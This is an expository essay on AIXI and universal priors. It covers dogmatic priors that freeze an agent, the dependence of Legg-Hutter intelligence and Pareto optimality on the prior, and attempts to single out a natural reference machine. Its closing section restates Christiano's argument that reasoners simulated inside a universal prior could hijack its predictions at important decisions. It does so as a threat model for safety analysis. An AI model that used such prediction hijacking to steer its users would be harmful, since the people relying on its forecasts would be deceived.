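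Let π be the policy of always pulling the old lever, which pays 0.5, and suppose ξ already assigns probability 1 to the new lever paying 0.9. Pulling the new lever is worth 0.9 × 1/11, or about 0.08, so the agent keeps pulling the old one. As in the earlier case, the agent tests the new lever only if the probability that it is good exceeds 5/9, but here that probability can never exceed 1/11.

Indirect evidence does not help either. The agent might read an accurate manual for the new lever, or watch someone else pull it a thousand times and collect 0.9 each time. These observations raise ξ's estimate of the new lever, but τ assigned them the same probabilities as ξ did, so they do not change τ's weight. To refute τ, the agent would have to depart and receive a percept other than reward 0 with a blank observation.

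The constant in the invariance theorem is small in this example. Every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its old weight, and a few informative observations would make up for that loss. A single observation could refute τ, but the agent never makes it.

The agent's errors all concern what would happen if it deviated from π. While it follows π, it gives each next percept exactly the probability ξ would give after the same history, because both parts of the mixture agree on it. Scoring these predictions therefore could not reveal the dogmatic prior, even if the scoring began at the first step. The agent's estimate of what π will earn also matches the estimate under ξ, and it converges to the truth, as it does for any Bayesian agent on its own policy.

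### Two wrong answers out of three

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to sequence prediction, the task at which universal mixtures do best. An agent predicts one bit at a time and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. A policy π that gets every third bit right and the others wrong earns an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 that an agent would earn by tossing a coin.

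With γ = 0.99, the value of π moves between 0.330 and 0.337, depending on how soon the next correct answer is due. This is well above 1/11, so an AIXI that is dogmatic about π with ε = 0.1 goes on giving two wrong answers out of three once it knows what π earns. (In the early steps ξ might undervalue π, and the designer may need a smaller ε to cover them. A small enough one exists for any computable sequence, because ξ's estimate is always positive and settles near 1/3.)

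This agent has only two possible answers, so each reward reveals which bit was correct, and a program that generates the sequence will soon predict every reward. The agent can be practically certain that its next answer will earn nothing, but it gives that answer anyway because it assigns a probability of 10/11 to the other answer ending all reward.

A shorter horizon lets the agent succeed at this task. An agent that cares only about the reward at the current step expects almost no reward for following π where π's answer is wrong. If ξ is confident that the opposite answer earns 1, the expected reward for departing from π is about 1/11, so the agent departs. Hutter showed in his 2005 book that AIXI with a constant horizon of one step succeeds at sequence prediction. Leike and Hutter attribute this to the agent being so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it.

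That claim is too general, at least for the paper's hell, which gives a reward of 0 from the step at which the agent departs from π. An agent with a one-step horizon at the two levers compares 0.5 for the old lever with 0.08 for the new one, so it stays with the old one. In the prediction task, the agent is freed because π regularly requires an action that earns nothing at that step. With a longer horizon, those steps are averaged with the others, giving an average reward of 1/3.

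Other familiar tasks lack this protection. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI going round any loop in a Markov decision process, or pulling any arm of a bandit, if the loop or arm has a nonzero expected reward. The same is true of other Bayesian agents if one can reweight their priors freely.

### When the agent breaks out

AIXI abandons π only when π has very little value under ξ. The theorem guarantees that AIXI follows π while this value is above ε, but AIXI may still follow π when the value is lower. It departs when π's value falls below ε/(1 + ε) times the value of the best alternative under ξ. If ε is 0.1 and the best alternative is worth 0.6, this threshold is about 0.055, so AIXI still follows π if π is worth 0.08.

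An operator who wants the agent to stop can therefore try to make sure that π earns nothing. On-policy convergence helps, since the agent's estimate of π's value will fall towards the true value of 0. But even rare rewards can keep π's value above ε. Suppose ε is one in a million, and a fault pays out a reward of 1 at random, once in every 100,000 steps on average. Then π is worth 0.00001, which is ten times ε, and the agent keeps following it.

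If the agent departs even once, at any time, the dogmatic prior permanently stops affecting its choices. From then on, the agent acts as an AIXI with the ordinary prior would act after the same history. After the departure, τ gives probability 1 to a blank observation with reward 0, so any other percept refutes it. Even if the agent does receive that percept, τ doesn't influence its choices, because all actions in hell are worth 0 and only ξ can favour one over another.

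### Any computable policy can be AIXI's policy

As a corollary, for any computable policy π and any margin, however small, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value from the first step onward is within that margin of π's value in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

To see why, let γ be 0.99 and the margin 0.01. The first 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, so an agent that copies π for 459 steps gets within 0.01 of π's value, whatever it does later. There are only finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, because some program reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A dogmatic prior built with an ε below the smallest of these values therefore keeps AIXI copying π for all 459 steps. This ε would be tiny, because the number of histories is astronomical and the smallest value may be extremely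 close to zero, but the definition of a universal prior sets no lower limit on ε.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, the result becomes exact. For any deterministic policy, there is a universal prior under which that policy's actions are the only optimal ones at every step. The policy need not be computable as a whole, since a program can store its actions for a finite lifetime in a table. Leike and Hutter summarise this by saying that every policy is an AIXI when the lifetime is finite. The indifference prior makes all policies tie, so a sensible tie-breaking rule would still produce sensible behaviour. Such a rule doesn't help here, because each policy has its own prior and there are no ties to break. This result is a problem for defining intelligent behaviour as whatever AIXI does.

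### A hell for every environment

The construction of τ uses ξ itself as one of the candidate environments. This works for the class of all lower semicomputable environments, which contains its own mixtures if the weights are also lower semicomputable, but many classes do not contain their mixtures. For example, an equal mixture of two deterministic environments is stochastic, so it is not in the class made up of just those two. Leike reworked the proof in his thesis to cover such classes.

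His version pairs every environment ν with a twin, which must also belong to the environment class. The twin behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π and turns into hell at the first departure. The dogmatic prior leaves a fraction ε of ν's original weight on ν and moves the rest to the twin, so the weights still add up to 1 and every environment keeps some weight. Departing is worth at most ε, so the agent again follows π whenever the value of π under ξ is more than ε.

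This version makes it easier to see how the agent can learn a lot about its world and still remain frozen. Suppose the new lever gives a reward of 0.9 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and the original weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Let ε be 0.1 and let π pull only the old lever. At some point the agent reads a label that could appear in A but not in B.

| Environment | Weight before the label | Weight after the label | Share after the label |
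|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Twin of A | 0.54 | 0.54 | 90% |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0% |
| Twin of B | 0.36 | 0 | 0% |

The agent has correctly ruled out B. If its prior had contained no twins, it would now be certain that the new lever gives a reward of 0.9 and would pull it. Instead, it values the new lever at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and stays with the reward of 0.5. Any evidence it gathers while following π is equally likely under an environment and its twin, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 in favour of A's twin over A.

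*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis, shows the same behaviour in a simulation of a small Bayesian agent on a grid, where a dispenser sometimes gives a reward of 100. The agent's prior assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps. A trap would give a reward of −5 per step forever, while waiting in the corner gave −1 per step. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never earned a positive reward. On a scale where the trap's reward is 0 and the dispenser's is 1, waiting scores about 0.04. The agent chose among a finite set of models and did not use a universal Turing machine, so a badly weighted prior was enough to produce this behaviour.

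### A prior that defeats proof

Leike adds a third bad prior, which works differently and targets AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that Hutter defined in his 2005 book. AIXItl searches through all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps each program, up to a maximum size, that it can prove never overstates the value of its own policy. At every step it runs each kept program for a limited time and takes the action given by the one with the highest stated value.

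Leike builds a universal machine that, before computing step k of any program, spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output a promised value of 2, which is too high because values never exceed 1. If the axioms are consistent, the search finds nothing, and the machine gives the same output as an ordinary one on every program. But a proof that some program never overstates its value would also have to show that the search never succeeds. The axioms would then prove their own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that they cannot do this if they are consistent. AIXItl therefore ends up with an empty list of programs and no action to take.

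This "Gödel prior" assigns the same probabilities as the ordinary one, so AIXI would behave as usual. It harms only an agent that requires a proof before it acts, and a different way of approximating AIXI avoids the problem. The dogmatic prior, by contrast, harms AIXI itself, which has unlimited computing power.

### Whether the frozen agent is making a mistake

A simple example illustrates the disagreement about what dogmatic priors show. Suppose there are two possible environments, and output 0 gives a reward of 0.01 in both. Once the agent outputs 1, it receives a reward of 1 at every step in the good environment and 0 in the bad one. If the agent's prior favours the bad environment by 1,000 to 1, outputting 1 has an expected reward of about 0.001 per step, so the agent outputs 0 forever, whatever its discount factor.

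Given its prior, the agent is clearly right to behave this way. Someone with good grounds to think that a door was almost certainly wired to a bomb would be right to leave it shut, even if there was no bomb. The construction therefore doesn't show a flaw in maximising expected reward. The problem is that no observation supported the agent's initial probabilities, which reflect only the machine chosen to measure simplicity. Telling an agent to use a simplicity prior is therefore incomplete without specifying that machine, though the same instruction is nearly complete for a predictor.

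This problem differs from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions. Here the threat has a probability of 10/11 when ε = 0.1, and no payoff is enormous, since all values lie between 0 and 1. A common proposal for Pascal's mugging is to ignore hypotheses below some probability threshold, but that would not help here because the ordinary mixture is closer to being discarded than the threat.

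A more promising remedy is a training phase in which a teacher makes the agent perform actions it would never choose. This refutes τ as soon as one forced deviation leads to anything other than hell. But the mixing lemma also allows a prior that puts the same weight on an environment where deviations lead to hell only after training ends, which no finite training phase can test. Another prior could put that weight on an environment where one reckless act, such as wrecking the agent's own power supply, earns a reward of 1 forever. No sensible teacher would order that act just to disprove the hypothesis. An agent with this kind of prior experiments too readily, so a rule that made it explore more would not help.

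A teacher needs some idea beforehand of which threats and promises to take seriously, and the prior was supposed to supply it. Every reasoner starts from some prior, and people also leave some fears untested. Someone who performs a ritual every evening so that the sun will rise has seen it rise every time, and each sunrise fits the theory that the ritual is necessary. Most people would say that this theory deserved very little credence to begin with, but a universal prior only has to give it some weight between 0 and 1, and that weight can be close to 1.

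## What remains of the claim that AIXI is optimal

In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. That is hard to reconcile with an AIXI that gives two wrong answers out of three. But Hutter had proved several optimality results about AIXI, and they remain true despite the bad priors. The dispute is about how significant those results are.

### A score that AIXI tops by definition

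Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they made this precise by averaging. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments ν, of w(ν) × V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of π in ν from the first step and w is a universal prior. The 2007 version uses the weights 2^(−K), covers only computable environments that never run out of percepts, and has no explicit discounting. Leike and Hutter apply the same formula to the wider class and the discounted values of AIXI theory.

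The sum on the right is the value of π in the universal mixture ξ. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this value, so it has the highest possible score, provided that the score and the agent use the same prior.

The earlier example with the light and two buttons shows how the score works. Environments A, B and C had prior weights in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. The agent can choose a button based on the light, so it has four deterministic policies. Only the second step gives a reward, so "value" here means the expected reward at that step.

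| Policy | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI (right if light, left if dark) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.395 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.390 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Opposite of AIXI (left if light, right if dark) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.195 |

AIXI comes first, but only on average. In A, the most probable environment, an agent that always presses left earns twice as much.

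With the full prior, every policy scores strictly between 0 and 1, because the prior gives some weight to hell, which rules out a score of 1, and some to heaven (reward 1 forever, whatever the agent does), which rules out a score of 0. A policy that minimises expected reward in ξ gets the lowest score, and Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister. Scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, since inverting the rewards turns one task into the other.

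No program can compute AIXI, but a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to the top score. If γ is 0.99, a table of AIXI's actions for every history of up to 459 steps is enough to come within 0.01. The table would be enormous, but it is finite, so a program can contain it.

### When the agent and the score use different priors

Suppose the first action decides everything: left leads to heaven and right leads to hell. By the mixing lemma, a universal prior can put 0.999 of its weight on this environment and share the remaining 0.001 among all environments in the ordinary way. A policy that begins with left then scores

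0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (its score under the ordinary prior)

which is more than 0.999. A policy that begins with right scores less than 0.001. Everything the agent does after its first action can change the score by at most 0.001, so an agent that opens with left and then bungles every task beats one that opens with right and never makes another mistake. No deterministic policy scores anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999. Leike points out that randomised policies fill the gap; tossing a coin for the first action scores about 0.5.

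Leike and Hutter use the same device against AIXI itself. For an AIXI with any prior, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, and they give this environment 0.999 of the weight in a new score. AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The environment is computable even though AIXI's policy is not, because the environment's program only has to contain AIXI's first action.

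Even if the measure stays fixed, changing the agent's prior can ruin its score. Whichever universal prior the measure uses, there is another that makes AIXI score as close to the minimum as one likes. For example, some computable policy scores within 0.005 of the minimum, for the same reason that computable policies can approach the maximum. A dogmatic prior, which gives weight to environments where departing from this policy leads to hell, can make AIXI's value differ from the policy's by less than 0.005 in every environment, and so on average as well. AIXI then scores within 0.01 of the minimum, even though it maximises expected reward exactly under its own prior.

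The remaining corollary is that for any computable policy π, even one as unintelligent as "do nothing", there is a universal prior under which π scores almost as high as any policy can. Leike and Hutter also derive this from the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI copies π for so long that π's score must be close to AIXI's, which is the maximum. That maximum may be low if π gets little reward, but other priors give "do nothing" a high score. For example, if a prior puts 0.999 of its weight on an environment that gives reward 1 at every step until the agent does something and 0 forever afterwards, "do nothing" scores more than 0.999.

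In 2013 Legg and Joel Veness proposed a symmetric prior, which gives each environment the same weight as a copy with inverted rewards, so that acting at random scores 1/2. "Do nothing" also scores 1/2, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the copy. "Do nothing" therefore no longer gets a high score, but it can still be near the top. If a symmetric prior puts 0.4995 on heaven (always maximum reward) and 0.4995 on hell (always minimum reward), every policy scores between 0.4995 and 0.5005, and "do nothing" is again within 0.001 of the top.

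A Legg-Hutter score therefore ranks agents only once a prior has been chosen, and a general preference for simplicity does not determine which one. Some readers reject the simplicity weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the definition as a conscientious attempt but does not accept Ockham's razor as a reason for it. Someone who takes that view has no reason to care which agent scores highest, even if everyone agrees on a reference machine.

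### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Another of Hutter's results uses a criterion that doesn't involve weights. One policy dominates another in a class of environments if it does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal in that class if no other policy dominates it. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its universal prior. A policy that dominated AIXI would have a higher weighted average, since every weight is positive, but AIXI already has the highest possible weighted average.

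In a small class of environments, this criterion rules out some policies. In the table above, AIXI does at least as well as "always right" in all three environments and better in A, so "always right" is not Pareto optimal. "Opposite of AIXI" also fails. "Always left" passes because it beats AIXI in A.

All four policies become Pareto optimal if two more environments are added to the class. In D, the light comes on, and then left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. In E, the light stays dark, and then right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0. "Opposite of AIXI" is the only policy that earns 1 in both D and E, so no other policy dominates it any more. AIXI no longer dominates "Always right" either, because AIXI earns 0 in E.

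Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments. If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history that both could have produced. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for π, which replays the percepts of that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is π's, and 0 forever otherwise. Both policies receive the same rewards until they diverge, so π has the higher value in this environment. If they diverge at step 100 and γ is 0.99, the difference is 0.37. The rival therefore does not dominate π, and a similar buddy environment can be constructed against any other rival.

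The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program has to store only one finite history and one action. AIXI is general because its class of environments is broad, but a class that broad contains a buddy environment for every policy. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including that of the agent that gets two answers out of three wrong. The same is true in many smaller classes, because the buddy environment has only finitely many states.

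Hutter also defined a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, which allows trade-offs between environments. It compares a policy with each rival, weights the gains and losses by the prior, and requires that the total never be negative. Against "always left" in the original three environments, AIXI loses 32 × 0.25 = 8 and gains 8 × 0.9 + 1 × 1 = 8.2, so it passes. This version does exclude policies, but Leike proves that it is equivalent to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so it depends on the prior in the same way.

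### The other candidates

Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper ends with a table of proposed notions of optimality and the problem with each. Leike revised and extended the table in his thesis a year later. The table below combines both versions and updates the row on strong asymptotic optimality.

| Notion | What it requires | The trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The best value in μ | The agent would have to know μ in advance |
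| Pareto optimality | No rival dominates the policy | Every policy has it |
| Balanced Pareto optimality, or maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence | The highest weighted average value | Depends on the prior |
| Self-optimisation | Convergence to the best value in every environment of the class | No policy achieves it in AIXI's class |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best value goes to zero | AIXI lacks it, as does every deterministic policy |
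| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall goes to zero | AIXI lacks it, though some other agents have it |
| Sublinear regret | Average reward lost per step goes to zero | Impossible in an environment class with traps |

In 2015 the entry for strong asymptotic optimality was "impossible". Cohen and colleagues later used a randomised agent to show that this is true only of deterministic policies.

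Regret is the total undiscounted reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for its environment. In Leike's two environments, where the actions leading to heaven and hell are swapped, any deterministic agent has a regret of m after m steps in one of them. Leike shows that regret can grow more slowly than time if the environment lets an agent recover from its mistakes, but his theorem also requires the agent's expected shortfall to approach zero, which AIXI's does not do in general.

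The claim that AIXI is self-optimising is still in circulation. Hutter's theorem applies only to classes of environments in which some policies converge to the best value in every environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* acknowledged that some classes have no such policies, and the class of all computable environments is one of them. Leike adds that the version of the theorem in Hutter's book caused "great confusion" because it was not very explicit about which policy produces the history. A Bayesian agent would learn enough from a history produced by a sufficiently exploratory policy to act optimally from then on, but AIXI has to learn from a history that it produces itself.

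*Quantum AIXI* (2025) nevertheless describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense, without further comment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also credits AIXI with both properties, but explains that a bad universal prior can stop it from converging to optimal action. The second account is the better guide, because every other policy is Pareto-optimal too, and only Bayesian agents with a narrower class of environments are self-optimising.

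Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only notion on the list that is achievable, excludes some policies and does not depend on a prior. AIXI does not satisfy it. It is also an odd standard for an agent that discounts the future, because such an agent gives most weight to its early steps and asymptotic optimality places no condition on any finite number of steps. Leike would have preferred guarantees about finite times, but these are impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. He leaves open what a good criterion would be.

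### Optimal relative to what

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of universal machine, but say it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

Genewein and colleagues described AIXI's optimality more favourably in 2026. They write that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that "no other agent achieves higher expected reward under this prior", which is the precise sense in which it is optimal. Genewein's co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, who proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. The 2026 statement is consistent with the earlier results because it restates the definition of AIXI, which the 2015 results take as their starting point.

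Someone who accepts a particular universal prior cannot expect more reward from any other agent than from AIXI with that prior, so AIXI sets an upper bound on the reward that person can expect from any design. Failure in one environment, or in many, therefore does not show that AIXI reasoned badly. But the same guarantee holds for any agent that maximises expected reward exactly under its own prior, including one whose prior makes it do nothing for as long as doing nothing yields a little reward. The guarantee does not ensure that the agent will do well in its actual environment.

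Under the relative reading, agents can be compared only once someone has named a machine. Calling a system "close to AIXI" without naming the machine conveys very little, because for a finite lifetime every deterministic policy is AIXI's policy under some prior. Some priors may still be more reasonable than others, but an argument for one has to come from somewhere other than the optimality theorems.

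The two readings lead to different conclusions when people reason from AIXI to ordinary tests. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised system, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. They add that as the set becomes broader and approaches the Legg-Hutter score, AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually. That guarantee holds only if the broader set weights its tasks as AIXI's prior does. Breadth alone is not enough, because the rigged measure that gives AIXI a score of at most 0.001 also gives every computable environment a positive weight.

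They also consider giving tasks that matter to people more weight in the score without excluding the rest. This amounts to choosing a different universal prior. An AIXI built with the new prior would get the highest score under the new weighting, but one built with the old prior might rank anywhere. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but warn that it may still matter in practice. The dogmatic prior shows that it can also matter in the limit for an agent that chooses its own actions.

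## Whether one universal prior can be singled out as the right one

If one universal machine were the right one, there would be a single AIXI and a single Legg-Hutter score, and a dogmatic prior would be a mistake. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called formally identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. He also suggested a more modest goal of listing several properties that a reasonable machine should have and showing that at least one machine has them all.

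### Machines that are hard to imitate

People can often tell which of two machines is the odd one, but the definition of a universal machine doesn't exclude the odd one. Müller (2010) gives an example in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, in which a string s records the results of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits prints s, so a program of random bits prints it with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its program begins with 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if it begins with 1. This machine is also universal, but a program of random bits makes it print s more than half the time.

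Müller noticed that the two machines differ in how easily they imitate each other. The odd machine needs one extra bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to run the odd machine's programs, because those bits have to include s.

He turned this into a random walk over all universal machines. The walk starts at any machine, which receives random bits. Once a machine has read a bit, it treats the rest of its input as some other machine would treat a fresh program, so each bit moves the walk from one machine to another. The walk should seldom reach machines that are hard to imitate. If only the two machines above existed, it would leave the odd one almost at once and then have only about a 2^(−1,000,000) chance of going back. With all universal machines included, the long-run share of time the walk spends at each machine could serve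 as that machine's weight, wherever the walk began. Averaging the priors of all machines with these weights would give a prior that didn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

Unfortunately, no such long-run shares exist. Müller proves this with a chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads the next i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Every machine in the chain is universal, because the right number of zeros always leads to the ordinary machine. But the chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃, and keeps halving, so the chance of never leaving is

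1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has more than a one in four chance of moving down the chain forever. Every universal machine can emulate every other, so the walk can reach M₁ from anywhere, and the long-run share of time it spends at each machine is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus.

The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines. In one of Müller's examples, all the machines in the set reset to the same universal machine whenever a certain string appears in their input. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller shows that this choice can't be unique either. If a set works, relabelling the outputs of all its machines by a computable rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1, gives another set that works just as well. He compares this to describing a box of gas, where one can list the particles' positions before or after their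 velocities, and neither order is the correct one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason.

His theorems cover only his own construction, and the extension to every other attempt is an informal argument. The argument is good, though, because any criterion that looks only at how machines imitate each other will treat a set of machines and its relabelled copy alike. A simple relabelling would hardly affect a predictor, since it changes the lengths of programs by only a few bits. It might matter to an agent, because swapping reward 0 with reward 1 is also a simple relabelling, and it turns an environment that always gives reward 1 into one that always gives reward 0.

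### Short translators

A less ambitious idea, which goes back to Hutter's 2005 book, is to fix a reference machine U and accept another machine only if U can run its programs using a short translator. One can also require that the other machine can run U's programs using a short translator. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the lengths of both translators for the machines behind their two bad priors.

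| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself, m is the agent's lifetime, π is the policy the agent keeps following, and ε is the value below which it may abandon π.

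A limit on translator length excludes the indifference prior for any agent that lives long enough, because a lifetime of 1,000 steps requires a translator of 1,000 bits. The limit is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. If ε = 2^(−10), the dogmatic machine can run U with a translator of about ten bits, which hardly anyone would call long. But the threat of hell then outweighs the ordinary mixture by 1,024 to 1. Departing from π is therefore worth at most 1/1,025 of the maximum value, and the agent follows π whenever π is worth more than that.

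| Length of translator | Share of the threat in the prior | Most that a departure can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 66.7% | 0.333 |
| 3 bits | 88.9% | 0.111 |
| 10 bits | 99.9% | 0.00098 |
| 20 bits | 99.9999% | 0.00000095 |

A stricter limit weakens the threat, but even a single bit is enough to keep the agent at the old lever in the two-lever example. The old lever gives a reward of 0.5. The new one actually gives 0.9, but the agent values trying it at only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

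The left-hand column does not help much either. To run the dogmatic machine, U needs a description of π and ε plus a fixed overhead. "Always pull the old lever" has a very short description and 2^(−10) is a simple number, so a limit here excludes only dogmas about complicated policies. Müller's odd machine, which is biased towards one long random string, fails this test by about a million bits, but a machine biased towards one simple policy passes.

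There is also a regress, because all of these lengths depend on U, which someone had to choose. Leike and Hutter concede that requiring short translators only moves the choice back to the reference machine. If the dogmatic machine were the reference, it would pass the test perfectly.

In practice, many people would be happy to use an ordinary programming language as the reference machine and trust that it does not produce a dogmatic prior. That seems reasonable, since the known machines that make AIXI behave badly were found by people looking for them. But it is still an assumption, because the general theorems about AIXI do not show that any particular language makes it behave well.

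### Waiting for more data

Defenders of universal priors often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there is enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that the choice is an issue only for short sequences. For any short sequence and any continuation, some machine predicts that continuation, but the machine's influence fades as the sequence grows. A predictor can also avoid starting with a short sequence if existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, is put before the new data.

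This reply relies on a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, which also underlies on-policy convergence. If two priors agree about which events have probability zero, each assigns probability one to their probabilities for all events converging as both are updated on the same data. Universal mixtures based on different machines meet this condition because each gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

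Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, accepts this reply for the sake of argument and shows that it conflicts with another one. When critics object that a universal mixture is uncomputable, defenders answer that programs can approximate it. But a usable approximation must itself be a computable assignment of probabilities, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every such assignment gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The proof uses the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. If the assignment is computable, a program can generate this sequence, and the probability assigned to the sequence at least halves with every bit.

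Two approximations may have different blind spots of this kind, and more data can then make them disagree more. Suppose one predictor treats every bit as the toss of a fair coin. Another gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to a sequence of nothing but zeros. After ten zeros, the second predictor's odds on the all-zero sequence are 1,024 to 1, while the first still gives the next zero a probability of one half. If the zeros continue, the second predictor's probability that they will continue forever approaches one, while the first's stays at zero. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that covers the general case. If one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two ending up in complete disagreement.

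One could require all acceptable approximations to have the same blind spots. They would then agree in the long run, but they would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which a universal prior is supposed never to do. So defenders can have guaranteed convergence or computability, but not both. Neth considers the reply that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. This would avoid the problem, but he doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones.

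The dilemma is a little less severe than it sounds. Two approximations that aren't guaranteed to converge may still do so on every sequence anyone encounters, because the sequences on which they fail to converge may be extremely elaborate. But relying on this requires an assumption about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

Neither option is much use to an agent that chooses its own actions. With a computable prior, the agent has no guarantee that its predictions will converge, even for what it observes. A true universal mixture provides that guarantee, but only for the consequences of the policy the agent follows. Reading all of science first, as Rathmanner and Hutter propose, would not weaken a dogmatic threat, because nothing the agent observes while following π is evidence against the threat.

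### Forcing the agent to try things

A training phase of forced actions, already considered as a remedy for dogma, might also make the choice of machine matter less. Agents that started with different machines would receive evidence about the same actions and should end up with similar beliefs. On this view, there is no single correct prior and no need for one. An absurd choice of machine would require an extremely long training phase, so there would still be a vague boundary between acceptable and unacceptable machines.

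The length of the phase need not be a serious obstacle. A thousand forced actions can cancel a thousand-bit bias if each produces an observation twice as probable under the true environment as under its rival.

A more serious difficulty is that the operators still need a sensible prior of their own. Suppose two theories of physics fit every observation so far, and the only experiment that could distinguish them would destroy the world if one of them were true. The operators can't learn from the training phase whether to run that experiment.

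Simplicity offers some protection against the other problem, a threat that begins only after training. A program that changes its behaviour at step N has to specify N, which takes about 20 bits for a typical number around a million. On an ordinary machine, this lowers the delayed threat's prior weight by a factor of about a million. But another machine may have a one-bit code for the step at which training ends, and on that machine the reduction almost disappears. Training can therefore correct a prior that is already fairly sensible, but deciding whether the prior is sensible still requires judgement.

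### A prior as somebody's belief

Subjective Bayesians reject the search for one correct prior. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. A person's probabilities must be consistent with each other and change with evidence according to Bayes' rule, but two people may start with different ones. Neth ends with this view and quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote that he was not distressed to accept that honest people who communicate freely may still disagree. A subjective Bayesian has no reason to be surprised when two priors fail to converge, because long-run agreement depends on some agreement at the start.

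On this view, the dogmatic prior is easy to avoid in practice, because a designer who doesn't believe that pulling a new lever leads to eternal punishment has no reason to build an agent that does. But the designer then has to write down a belief about every computable environment, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. The view also provides no grounds for criticising a designer who sincerely holds the dogma, so it abandons the hope that simplicity would settle such questions impartially.

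It may not be clear whether a prior expresses belief. If a designer halves the weight of one environment and doubles all reward there, AIXI makes the same choices. Its behaviour therefore can't show whether a large weight means that an environment is probable or that success in it matters a lot. To the extent that weights reflect how much success matters, there may be no fact that makes one prior correct.

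### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

Nobody can say which machine is natural, but Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a universal prior might mislead its users even if the machine were perfectly natural. His argument concerns prediction, so it would apply even to a system that never acts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) and *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) both restate it.

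1. A universal prior penalises programs for their length but not for how long they run or what happens inside them. Some short programs compute whole universes.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve, acquire enormous computing power and want to influence other universes.
3. These beings can work out who elsewhere uses a universal prior for important decisions. They can simulate those users' observations faithfully up to a decision and then alter what comes next.
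4. The programs that contain such beings have at least as much combined weight as the programs that describe the users' real situation.
5. Therefore, when an important decision arrives, the beings have substantial control over what the universal prior predicts.

The inference is sound enough. Both kinds of program have predicted every past observation correctly, so only their prior weights distinguish them. Most of the dispute concerns the premises, especially the fourth.

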